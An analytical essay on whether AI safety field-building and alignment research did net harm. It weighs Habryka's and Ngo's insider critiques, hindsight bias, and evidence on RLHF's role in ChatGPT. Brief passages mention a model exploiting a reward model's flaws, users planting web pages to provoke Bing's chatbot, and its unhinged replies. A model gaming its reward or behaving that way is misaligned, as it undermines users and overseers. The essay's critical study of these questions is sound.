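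Recruitment changed careers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, a quarter named a university group and 5% named Lightcone. Altogether, 60% named something that Bergal's team funded, though Bergal warns that the team ran the survey itself and found some respondents through the organisations it was asking about. Habryka and Bergal agree that recruitment works but disagree about whether the recruits make things better, which the survey didn't measure.

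Habryka also complained about deference and reputation. Several influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with moderation. The posts argued that OpenAI didn't take alignment very seriously, or that gene drives against malaria or research on raising human intelligence were good ideas. None of them had first tried arguing in the comments. Habryka also admitted giving in to social pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the office, and he feared that by making LessWrong look respectable he had narrowed what people felt able to say on it. Pace disliked how quickly anyone who showed some intelligent thought became a "great researcher" for newcomers to learn from. He could think of fewer than a dozen people who had done really great work.

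### What the closure cost him

Habryka first addressed the people who were about to lose their office space, and it's hard to see what he could have gained from them by saying that their field might be harmful. He also criticised the two things he was best known for, the website and the office. This is good evidence that he meant what he wrote.

The closure itself is weaker evidence, because Lightcone had other reasons for it. Lightcone had bought a run-down Berkeley hotel with a $16.5 million loan from Jaan Tallinn, and at first planned to move the office there. FTX, which supplied $4 million of Lightcone's roughly $9.5 million in grants in 2022, had collapsed. Pace complained that running two sites took too much staff time and that offices are hard to experiment with. A commenter believed that the organisations in the building had raised money for a new office within weeks, from the same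 funders. So the residents' work continued, and a director with no doubts about AI safety might have closed the office too.

Habryka dates his list of worries to October 2022, the month before FTX collapsed. If that date is right, the collapse can't have caused those worries, though it is the obvious rival explanation for his doubts because it came only two months before the announcement. Readers have only his word for the date, but the contents of the list fit it. The list never mentions FTX, while the message he wrote in January opens with FTX as the obvious case of community-building gone wrong.

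Habryka wrote that FTX's collapse gave his loss of trust "a substantial boost", and one argument in his January message relies on it directly. Anthropic's plan, as he saw it, was to build powerful models, gain influence and then behave better than the others who had it. That only works if Anthropic's leaders are trustworthy, and he doubted that he could judge their character much better than he could judge that of FTX's leaders. A reader who thinks FTX was a freak event has reason to discount this argument, but not the ones he made in October.

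### A motive he named himself

Near the end of the list, Habryka questioned his own reasoning. He thought "a bunch of this" came from a more ordinary feeling: "I feel alienated by my social environment changing and becoming more professionalized". He added that people who feel that way often come up with fancy rationalisations for preferring how things used to be. He also felt somewhat threatened as the field began to demand advanced machine-learning skills, and he worried about being left out of inner circles.

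Alienation could explain some of his reasons much better than others. Let p and q again be the chances of believing a true claim and a false one, leaving his feelings aside, and let s be the chance that alienation alone would have convinced him either way. The likelihood ratio is then

(p + s(1 − p)) / (q + s(1 − q))

The table keeps the earlier illustrative values of p and q. The values of s are guesses about how well each complaint fits the feeling he described.

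| Claim | p / q | s | Likelihood ratio | 40% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labs that the movement helped to start sped AI up a lot | 60% / 40% | 10% | 1.39 | 48% |
| Much alignment research is really capabilities research | 60% / 40% | 20% | 1.31 | 47% |
| Aggressive recruitment has made the field worse | 60% / 40% | 40% | 1.19 | 44% |
| Deference and concern for reputation have damaged its thinking | 60% / 40% | 50% | 1.14 | 43% |
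| Influential people asked him to delete posts | 90% / 10% | 10% | 4.79 | 76% |

If Habryka had not felt alienated, each of his four judgments would raise a reader's confidence from 40% to 50%, and the event would raise it to 86%. So his admission removes most of the weight from his conclusions about newcomers and culture, but fairly little from his conclusions about the labs. His report of the requests to delete posts remains strong evidence that people made them, however much he missed the old LessWrong. A reader who had already assumed that any veteran of a growing movement would feel this way should not discount his conclusions again, having learned nothing from the admission.

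We should also expect an alienated witness to blame newcomers and spare old friends. Pace's message fits this better than Habryka's. Pace listed OpenAI, Anthropic, FTX and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) among the projects that lacked his values, and regretted that MIRI and two other old institutions had closed or lost support. A commenter who had been an Oxford philosopher in effective altruism's early days, and admitted that this biased him, objected that this made no sense on Pace's own premises, because if the main harm was speeding up AI, MIRI and the people around it deserved a good part of the blame for getting so many others interested in AI. Habryka had blamed the rationality community, along with everybody else, for the labs, which is a reason to keep s low for his claim about them.

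### Exhausted people and people who leave

Habryka wrote of doom, stress and a lack of direction. He didn't say that he was burnt out, and nobody else can say whether he was. But critics of disillusioned insiders often suggest that exhaustion has coloured their memories, and psychologists have some general evidence about this. In a study of about a thousand people who worked in education, Renzo Bianchi and colleagues (2020) asked participants to recall words from a list of positive and negative ones. Those with more symptoms of burnout tended to remember more of the negative words and fewer of the positive ones. The same group found a similar bias in how people interpreted ambiguous material. Depressive symptoms went with the same patterns, and the studies can't show whether exhaustion caused those patterns. Remembering a word list is also very different from judging a decade of work. If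 the effect carries over, it should matter most where the facts are ambiguous, such as whether a newcomer at lunch was sincere.

Another dispute gives a more direct check on Habryka's memory. In the discussion of the closure, he harshly criticised William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had been his boss at CEA. After they talked, Habryka posted corrections. He no longer thought that MacAskill had been absent as chief executive, and he accepted MacAskill's account that CEA had not chosen its main project to get into a prestigious start-up programme. Both corrections favoured MacAskill, who was also their source. Habryka stood by most of his criticism and thought that other people had misled them both. He had also told readers that disgruntled former employees are not rare and that it makes sense to adjust for this, which looks like sound advice in his own case.

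Sociologists have studied disillusioned insiders most closely in new religious movements. Trudy Solomon (1981) surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church, the "Moonies". Those who had more contact with the anti-cult movement, for instance through "deprogramming" meant to break their faith, were more hostile to the church and more likely to say it had brainwashed them. Some may have sought out the church's opponents because they were already angry, so the survey can't show how much the contact changed their accounts.

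Stuart Wright (1984) interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishnas or the Children of God. About two-thirds said they were wiser for the experience, while 9% felt duped or brainwashed and 7% felt angry. His book *Leaving Cults* (1987) compared people who had left with members who had stayed. Massimo Introvigne (1999) surveyed about 120 former members of New Acropolis, a controversial group in France, and found that only about a tenth had become active opponents. These opponents were more likely than the others to have been in touch with anti-cult organisations.

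If AI safety resembles these movements at all, the people who denounce it are a poor sample of those who leave. Suppose that a tenth of leavers are hostile and half of those speak out, while 5% of the others do. Hostile leavers then make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%, of everyone who speaks out, and a journalist who collected public statements would conclude that most leavers are hostile.

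The comparison is weak in several ways, though. Alignment researchers aren't kidnapped and argued out of their beliefs, as some former Moonies were. Former Moonies were mostly describing what had happened to them, while Habryka was estimating an effect on the whole world, and firsthand experience helps much less with that. A hostile account may also be accurate, since Solomon and Wright measured how people felt about their old groups, not how the groups had behaved. Most importantly, Habryka was still running one of the movement's main institutions when he wrote his list, and there is no sign that the movement's opponents had coached him.

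### What he has said since

If Habryka's doubts were a passing mood, they should have faded after the office closed. He soon returned to providing space for the movement. Lightcone renovated the hotel for about $6 million and opened it as Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and research programmes. A reader of *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* later asked how an office could be possibly harmful in early 2023 and a fancier version of it a priority in early 2025. Pace answered that the team had always believed in physical spaces and had only come to regret the particular community it had invested in. The terms had also changed. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, had sent its trainees to the old office, and it paid well over $100,000 to use part of the hotel for two months.

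In late 2024 Habryka appealed to the public for $3 million. He told donors that he personally thought no organisation had reduced AI risk more cost-effectively than Lightcone over the previous five years. He also said that the harm done by the wider social circle was probably comparable to the good it did, "with unclear overall sign". The second statement deserves more weight because few fundraisers volunteer such doubts, whereas the first is roughly what a fundraiser would say anyway.

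By early 2025 Habryka had left the effective altruism forum. In *Quick takes*, a page of short posts there, he wrote that he was sad to see his own actions "indirectly contribute to much harm". He complained that a closed set of leaders now ran the movement and that arguments no longer changed what it did. He was no surer than before whether the overall effect was good or bad: "It sure seems like we all made a difference, just unclear what sign." At the end of 2025, when Lightcone again needed about $2 million, he told donors that its influence on how the world was dealing with AI was "probably for the better".

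Bergal's article set off another argument in March 2026. One participant said that if the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic counted as a result of building up the field, then field-building had probably been strongly net-negative. The reply was that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits as broadly, and that the movement's long public record of worrying about AI, and its place as one of the few sources people turned to for ideas about what to do, might outweigh the harm from acceleration. The reply is almost certainly Habryka's, because another participant rejected the charge for "reasons close to the ones Habryka gives" and then gave the same reasons. Its author still thought it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that field-building had been strongly net-negative to date.

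Habryka's doubt outlasted the FTX scandal, the closure and three years of other work, so a bad winter is unlikely to explain it. He does seem to have become somewhat more favourable. By then he had new evidence, including *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast whose website Lightcone built, but he also had donors to persuade, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the change.

In the same exchange, Habryka said that field-building was predictably very bad when it mostly funnelled people into places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or becoming personally powerful, and predictably very good when it put them where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. By that rule, the old office, which helped to staff OpenAI and Anthropic, looks bad, while LessWrong, which Habryka still runs, looks good.

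## Richard Ngo's 2026 history of alignment research

Habryka complained that much alignment research looked suspiciously like capabilities research. Richard Ngo makes a similar complaint in a history of the field, and he saw a good part of that history himself. He joined DeepMind in 2018, worked on its AGI safety team, and moved to OpenAI in 2021. In 2026, after leaving OpenAI, he began a series of LessWrong posts called *What Just Happened*. The second part, "Pragmatism and Pessimization", argues that alignment researchers did much to advance AI at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic while giving safety as the reason.

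### How safety became a reason to build bigger models

Ngo's account of OpenAI centres on Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. Christiano expected AGI to come gradually and without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, so researchers could learn a lot by practising on existing systems. Ngo thinks events have supported Christiano on both points. But Christiano didn't publicly criticise OpenAI while working there, and people took his good predictions as support for the company's whole strategy.

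Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, argued that useful safety research needed stronger models. He pushed OpenAI from GPT-1 to GPT-2 and then GPT-3, which took 10,000 chips to train. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed this internally. Another project, WebGPT, let a model browse the internet. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's first researchers, suggested that models would be more honest if they could look things up, and several alignment researchers joined the project. ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher who was on the team around then described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

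DeepMind's leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds, and they paid little attention to GPT-1 and GPT-2. Ngo gives most of the credit for changing this to Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who came from OpenAI. Irving argued that text contains much of what humans know about the physical world. In 2020 he and a colleague started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot that Ngo considers important for Google's later Gemini models.

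Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment "directly". Ngo objects that the company was inventing the assistant to have something to align. He expects the same problem with its current attempts to automate alignment research, because a model that is good at alignment research will also be good at capabilities research.

### What Ngo claims and what he leaves open

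Ngo doesn't give a net-negative verdict, though a reader could easily take his history for one. He writes that he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he can't do that kind of large-scale reasoning reliably. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals, a tendency he calls pessimization, "can't be trusted with great power", and that neither can communities that fail to hold them accountable.

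Ngo thinks alignment researchers take their effect on the world more seriously than any other community of that size, and he doesn't think they are unusually unethical. He also thinks most progress on alignment still comes from people close to the field, but he would no longer promote the field as a whole.

So Ngo leaves out the value judgment and most of the counterfactual, and keeps the history and the motives. That makes his claim easier to support than the full verdict, though the word "pessimization" still implies a counterfactual. The field set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and whether it did the opposite depends on what it is compared with. One commenter compared it with a world that had no safety movement, and thought alignment would be further behind there. Another imagined the same movement refusing to do any capabilities work, and thought alignment would then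 be further ahead at today's level of AI. The second commenter accepted the first one's point, and the two views are compatible, because the movement may well have helped alignment and still have done much worse than it could have.

In the discussion of the first part of *What Just Happened*, Ngo explained that by pessimizing he means pushing in the wrong direction, not necessarily reaching the worst possible result. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* attributes most of what he describes in activist movements to ordinary failures. A commenter on the first part of the series offered an ordinary explanation for this case too, which is that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak. If so, even honest and careful people who worked on both would have mostly advanced capabilities, and the result would be little evidence about whom to trust.

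### Knowing how it turned out

Ngo was writing almost four years after ChatGPT's release, about people who had to decide before it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how much knowing an outcome can change people's judgment of how likely it had seemed. Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment* describes his three studies, in which people read 150-word accounts of historical or clinical events, each followed by four possible outcomes. One account described an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who didn't know the result gave a British victory about a one-in-three chance. Fischhoff told others that the British had won, and they said the chance of a British victory would have seemed well over half beforehand.

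Fischhoff also told some participants that the Gurkhas had won, and they rated a Gurkha victory as more likely than the uninformed group did. The participants can't all have been learning from history, because he had told different groups different outcomes. The effect persisted when he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

Outcome bias is the related mistake of judging the quality of a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in 1988 by describing a physician who chose to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the decision more highly when they read that the patient had lived than when they read that the patient had died. They were given the odds, so they weren't simply misjudging the risk.

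Hindsight bias is reliable but not huge. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't know it. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) reviewed 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. They called that small and suspected that the bias came mostly from how people think rather than what they want to believe. If so, a reader with no stake in AI would be prone to it too.

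Gilad Feldman and colleagues have since repeated both Fischhoff's experiment and Baron and Hershey's with hundreds of participants, and found both biases again. Other recent results are more mixed. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* (2021), people's memories of their own predictions shifted towards what had happened, yet they rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand. Memory may be the main concern in Ngo's case, since he relies on it so often.

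Telling people to ignore what they know doesn't help much either. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (2022), participants judged twice how likely an outcome had been, once as if they didn't know it had happened (foresight) and once using that knowledge (hindsight), in varying order. Two weeks later, the experimenters asked all of them for the foresight judgment again. Participants who had made the hindsight judgment last gave the real outcome a 63% chance, compared with 54% for those who had made the foresight judgment last.

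Roese and Vohs (2012) report in *Hindsight Bias* that the better the story, the stronger the bias, and Ngo has a very good story, in which the same thing happens at three companies in a row. Roese and Vohs recommend thinking of other explanations for what happened, but Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that had tried to reduce it, so this may not do much by itself. Records from before the outcome are a better remedy because they don't depend on anyone's self-discipline.

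Roese and Vohs add that it is fine to use hindsight to plan what to do next. It is a mistake to fault people for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen. By that standard, Ngo is easier to defend when he advises today's researchers to stop relying on arguments that turned out badly than when he calls the people who used them insincere.

Outcomes can still be evidence about the people behind them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety work backfires 40% of the time when honest and careful people do it, and 60% of the time when people are fooling themselves. One backfire then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a reader's confidence that the people involved were fooling themselves from 40% to 50%. Three independent backfires would have a ratio of 1.5³, or about 3.4, and raise it to 69%. But the three companies weren't independent, because Irving took his arguments from OpenAI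 to DeepMind, and Amodei went from OpenAI to Anthropic. The reader's confidence should therefore end up between 50% and 69%, probably nearer 50%.

### What people wrote at the time

Ngo's main claims rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | When somebody recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic built an assistant so as to have something to align | Anthropic's first paper | 2021 |
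| Amodei wanted stronger models partly for safety research | His words to the journalist Karen Hao | 2019 |
| Safety arguments drew alignment researchers to WebGPT | The memories of Ngo and of a colleague who disliked those arguments | 2026 |
| People used "overhangs" to justify speeding up AI | Posts by Christiano and Altman; Ngo's memory of Altman | 2023 for the posts, 2026 for the memory |
| People promoted language models as a safer path than DeepMind's | Ngo's memory | 2026 |
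| Many of these arguments were insincere | Ngo's inference from what people did | 2026 |

The overhang argument, which Altman also used, is that early progress uses up slack that would otherwise make later progress dangerously fast. Ngo quotes two passages from Christiano, one comparing low investment in language-model agents to "dry tinder" and one warning that holding back would lead to "faster and more abrupt change later". These are Christiano's own words, so they don't depend on Ngo's memory. But both passages, and the Altman blog post that Ngo cites, were written in 2023, after ChatGPT came out. They show how people defended rapid progress once it was under way, but not why OpenAI trained GPT-3 three years earlier.

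Ngo complains that people picked whichever input to AI they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would hold progress back later. That assumption fails when every input is being sped up by somebody. Some safety advocates, for example, worked on visas for AI researchers, and some considered starting a European AI project.

One commenter thought that Ngo had answered the wrong version of the argument. Everyone agreed that working faster would bring powerful AI sooner, the commenter wrote, and the hope was that progress would then be slower once AI got close to dangerous, when each month of safety research might be worth much more. In a made-up example, this critical stretch would last six weeks if AI arrived on schedule, but six months if it arrived two years early, with a quarter of the hardware. The early start loses 24 ordinary months and gains 4.5 critical ones, which is worthwhile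 only if a critical month is worth more than about five ordinary ones. If the early start also sets off an investment boom that supplies the missing hardware, the 24 months are lost for no gain. The five largest technology companies now invest more than the whole world puts into oil and gas production, so Ngo's case seems stronger. But that judgment relies on hindsight, and few people in 2019 would have predicted spending on that scale.

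The evidence against Altman personally is better because it doesn't depend on how AI turns out. Ngo remembers him arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress would reduce a hardware overhang, and Altman's blog post supports this. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add hardware as fast as possible. The two positions are hard to reconcile, though Altman might have changed his mind.

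The case about language models is much weaker. Ngo recalls "various people" at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the company's own approach, reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. He doesn't remember who first argued this, and the post he links to as an example is more recent. He grants that it may have been good reasoning at the time, but thinks it much more likely that people were rationalising what they wanted to do anyway, because researchers at all three companies later added reinforcement learning to their language models, which people who feared it should not have done. I don't think that follows, because someone could fear agents trained from scratch by trial and error in a simulated world and still be willing to adjust a chatbot that way.

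Ngo's method also makes a charge of insincerity hard to disprove. He says he doesn't take people's stated motives as authoritative, so a document giving a safety reason can't count for much against him, though behaviour can. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for a small organisation that does alignment theory, which is surprising if prestige and a feeling of importance had drawn them to OpenAI. Ngo replied that a few years at an AI company bring most of the benefits, so leaving afterwards isn't very inconsistent with his view. That may be true, but then whether someone stays or leaves is weak evidence about their motives.

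Researchers' silence also has more than one explanation. Ngo thinks alignment researchers flinched from criticising powerful people. Someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018 recalls that the company monitored everything staff said in public, and that controversy led to a stern email or a meeting. When researchers got questions about extinction, the company steered them towards talking about health and climate. Some researchers may have disagreed with their employer and kept quiet to avoid trouble.

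Ngo sometimes checks himself against the record. While writing, he reread an old LessWrong post that questioned the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, and found that he had strongly downvoted it. He says he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, but unlike the vote itself, this motive is a reconstruction, and he introduces it with "I think".

Ngo also changed his mind when others produced evidence. He had written that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even the "scaling laws" paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with size. One commenter replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and another had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as the senior author. He retracted the claim, though he suspected the source was being too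 kind. Elsewhere, the essay still treats the paper's release as a sign that Amodei had no coherent plan.

Ngo inferred a motive from an outcome here, and the inference failed the first time somebody checked it. His other inferences about motives therefore deserve less trust, even though he handled the correction well. On another occasion, a commenter showed him that Yudkowsky had praised an OpenAI paper on training models with human feedback. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking the work "was a reasonable bet at the time, and just looks bad in hindsight".

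If language models had stalled in 2021, the same researchers would seem to have wasted a few years on chatbots. Irving might seem to have tried to steer DeepMind in a safer direction if its simulated worlds had produced a dangerous agent. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, admits he doubted that Sparrow's method would work, so its success wasn't obvious even to experts.

Amodei can't use this defence so easily. According to Ngo, he circulated a document around 2018 arguing that more computing power would be enough to take AI a very long way. Anyone who believed that had every reason to expect bigger models to speed up AI. A few outsiders, including Scott Alexander, also criticised OpenAI's strategy before ChatGPT. So people did raise the objection at the time, although hindsight makes them easier to remember than those who worried about things that never happened.

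### What a history of actions leaves out

The most detailed objection in the replies to *What Just Happened* came from the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI systems whose output is hard for people to check. This is evidently Sam Marks, since other commenters call the person Sam and Sam Marks's MATS profile lists him as the head of an oversight team at Anthropic.

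Marks agreed that many of Ngo's examples of acceleration seemed right, but objected that Ngo treated the benefits of alignment research as close to zero. Marks wrote that things could be worse. Today's AIs could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't. They roughly narrate their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also somewhat useful for tasks that can't be marked automatically, such as investigating another AI's behaviour, when they might have been good only at making money. Marks thinks building AI out of language models probably had a lot to do with all three.

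Ngo answered that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck. Marks conceded there had been plenty of luck. Still, a historian who attributes bad results to people's choices and good ones to luck will reach a gloomy conclusion about almost any field. Ngo declined to add up the benefits because he doesn't think anyone can evaluate such counterfactuals reliably. If he is right, nobody can reliably evaluate the harms either, and his essay describes many more harms than benefits.

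Marks has a job to defend, and acknowledged this by offering to be "a central example" of someone Ngo would want to persuade to move on. So Marks's opinion that alignment research has been worthwhile is weak evidence by itself. The list is stronger evidence, because readers can check, without trusting anyone at Anthropic, whether AIs narrate their thoughts. But customers also want assistants that behave, so companies might have built AI that way anyway, and readers can't check that. Marks's concessions deserve the most weight, including that the overhang arguments were "bad or half-baked in retrospect" and that speeding up a favourite AI company is very unlikely to be the best way to improve the world.

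Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, raised a different problem, writing that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken." At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models were bad at acting as agents and how to fix it, including by giving them somewhere to write out their thoughts. These fixes looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and continued its theoretical work. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, although its funding has grown since 2026.

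A paper that sped up AI is on the public record, but an idea that somebody kept quiet usually leaves no trace. Any history that relies on publications will therefore make the field look more reckless than it was. Ngo does mention that MIRI kept its research private by default and that Anthropic held back its chatbot before ChatGPT came out, but he can only include the cases of restraint he has heard of.

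Anyone can claim to have had a brilliant idea and kept it secret. Kulveit's own account has this weakness, and it flatters his group. One commenter suggested publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of such ideas, which would reveal nothing at the time but prove later who had them. Another had considered this and decided that writing the ideas up well enough would take too much work. Even if someone did have such an idea, withholding it may not have slowed anything down. A researcher who had urged an open-source AI group not to publicise step-by-step prompting was later unsure whether this had made any difference.

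### Ngo's own stake

Kulveit also said that people pay attention to Ngo partly because he worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and that the money he made there lets him work on whatever interests him. Ngo agreed, and wrote that his prestige and money from OpenAI should make people "more skeptical of both me personally and also the strategies I'm endorsing", since it is easier to recommend sacrifices after doing well yourself. He had already admitted in the essay that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined.

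That admission was against Ngo's interest, which makes it good evidence about him. It is much weaker evidence about his colleagues, because he can't report their motives as directly as his own. He also says that similar emotional drives warped the reasoning of most people who joined before him, though he allows that they probably cared less about prestige than he did.

Ngo's present interests matter more than his old salary. Another commenter observed that his contrarian posts have won him a lot of status, perhaps more than he had at OpenAI. He now works on agent foundations, a mathematical approach to understanding agents, and says he is writing the series in significant part to convince talented people to do more foundational research. He is therefore competing for recruits with the people he criticises. Marks thinks Ngo overrates his own ability to recognise real progress in such work.

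## The dispute over training chatbots with human feedback

Ngo's charge that alignment researchers did much to advance AI is easiest to check for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that human raters prefer. Safety researchers developed much of the method. Critics say it turned language models into products people wanted, and so set off a wave of investment. Unlike most charges against safety work, this one can be checked against measurements, because OpenAI counted how often raters preferred the trained models' answers.

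### From comparisons to ChatGPT

A language model such as GPT-3 starts out by learning to predict the next piece of text on a web page. If someone types a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions, since some web pages are lists of questions. RLHF trains it to do what the user wants instead, in three steps:

1. Collect comparisons. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
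2. Train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the rankings.
3. Optimise against the reward model. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started, because the reward model copies the raters' tastes imperfectly and a model that chases the score too hard will exploit its mistakes.

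Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015. He and his colleagues at OpenAI got it to work in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2019 a team under Geoffrey Irving had applied it to language models. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to make GPT-3 follow the instructions of OpenAI's customers, and called the result InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

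About 40 contractors first helped write model answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to train the reward model. The dispute is largely about how good a chatbot would have been if OpenAI had stopped after supervised fine-tuning.

ChatGPT used techniques from InstructGPT. Ngo recounts that it also took much of its code from WebGPT, a web-browsing model that already answered questions and used RLHF.

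### What Christiano and Habryka say

Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He argued that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation worked nearly as well, and that cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but by then other people would have had every reason to develop it.

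Christiano also thought that safety research needed training with human feedback. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so they weren't interested in how this would fail in very capable systems. Christiano wanted to get to methods for supervising such systems, including debate, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge, and these methods also have to learn from an expensive overseer. He thought it unwise to slow AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a better tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

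Oliver Habryka, whose wider doubts about the field came to a head the same week, replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He said RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In his view, companies had struggled to sell chatbots because they couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, and RLHF had removed that bottleneck. He said he had been making this argument for two years, and that Christiano had replied that capabilities researchers would already be using RLHF if it were so valuable. If Habryka remembers correctly, he predicted the effect before ChatGPT, so his argument would not be a product of hindsight bias. He admitted that he might have the details wrong and suggested checking their old comments.

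Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had made it easy to try and built it for ordinary users to talk to, while earlier models were for developers. He also thought most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations instead of human feedback.

### Which GPT-3 the raters saw

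The InstructGPT results are the best evidence on this, though they aren't fully independent, because Christiano co-wrote the paper. But his interest now is in the method's effect looking small, since he is accused of speeding up AI with it. When the paper came out, eight months before ChatGPT, he had an interest in the effect looking large because he was presenting the method.

Ouyang and colleagues report that raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. In *What Just Happened*, Ngo quotes this result against Christiano and adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised fine-tuning. If it had, the result would strongly undermine Christiano's claim about imitation.

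The 175-billion-parameter model in that comparison was plain GPT-3, which had not been trained on the contractors' answers. The result also held when the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions. The same chart compares all the other models with the supervised version, which may be why Ngo misread it. Christiano never said that plain GPT-3 was as good as a model with RLHF, so the hundredfold difference in size doesn't contradict him.

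Another result in the paper does test his claim, and it goes against him, though less dramatically.

| InstructGPT compared with | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | 73% |
| GPT-3 after training on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks | 78% |
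| GPT-3 after training on T0, another such collection | 79% |

The reward model's formula converts these percentages into points, so a preference rate of 85% is a lead of 1.73 points and 73% is a lead of about 1.02. If all the raters' preferences fit on one such scale, imitation supplied about two-fifths of the improvement over plain GPT-3, and RLHF supplied the rest. This estimate is rough, because the same arithmetic would put GPT-3 with worked examples slightly ahead of the supervised model, whereas the paper ranks them the other way round. Still, the claim that imitation does "nearly as well" seems too generous.

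Christiano has one good answer to this, which is that InstructGPT used more human work than the supervised model, since it started from that model and then also learned from a large set of rankings. If OpenAI had spent that extra work on more and better example answers, imitation might have closed some of the gap.

Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, raised a different problem, which Ngo reports in a footnote. The raters who judged InstructGPT had also produced its training data, so the model may have learned to please those raters in particular. Ngo first wrote that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded in the comments that it might bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down".

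The researchers had checked for this by hiring more raters, who had produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original ones. They also split the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters whose data they were trained on. So the model doesn't seem to have been fitted to a few individuals' preferences. But both sets of raters came from the same suppliers, and neither had written the customer requests whose responses they were judging. Barnes could still be right if contractors in general like things that customers don't.

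### Bing, Hassabis and two more OpenAI models

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, came out soon after Christiano's post and quickly became known for unhinged replies. Habryka saw it as a natural experiment. He thought Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and that the result was "economically unviable".

His evidence about the training was a guess by the independent writer Gwern, though Ngo's 2026 history states it as fact. Even if Gwern was right, one commenter thought Microsoft had just trained Bing badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Bing also searched the web, and some users planted pages there to provoke it. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation but doubted it. He offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave Bing with much worse failures than ChatGPT.

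Demis Hassabis has no obvious stake in whether Christiano or Habryka is right. Ngo quotes him as saying of DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." He was admitting that he had been wrong to doubt Sparrow's method, which makes him more believable. But he had just said that the "raw networks" were not very compelling to talk to, so he was comparing RLHF with no tuning at all, the same comparison behind the hundredfold result. We can't tell from the remark how he would rate imitation.

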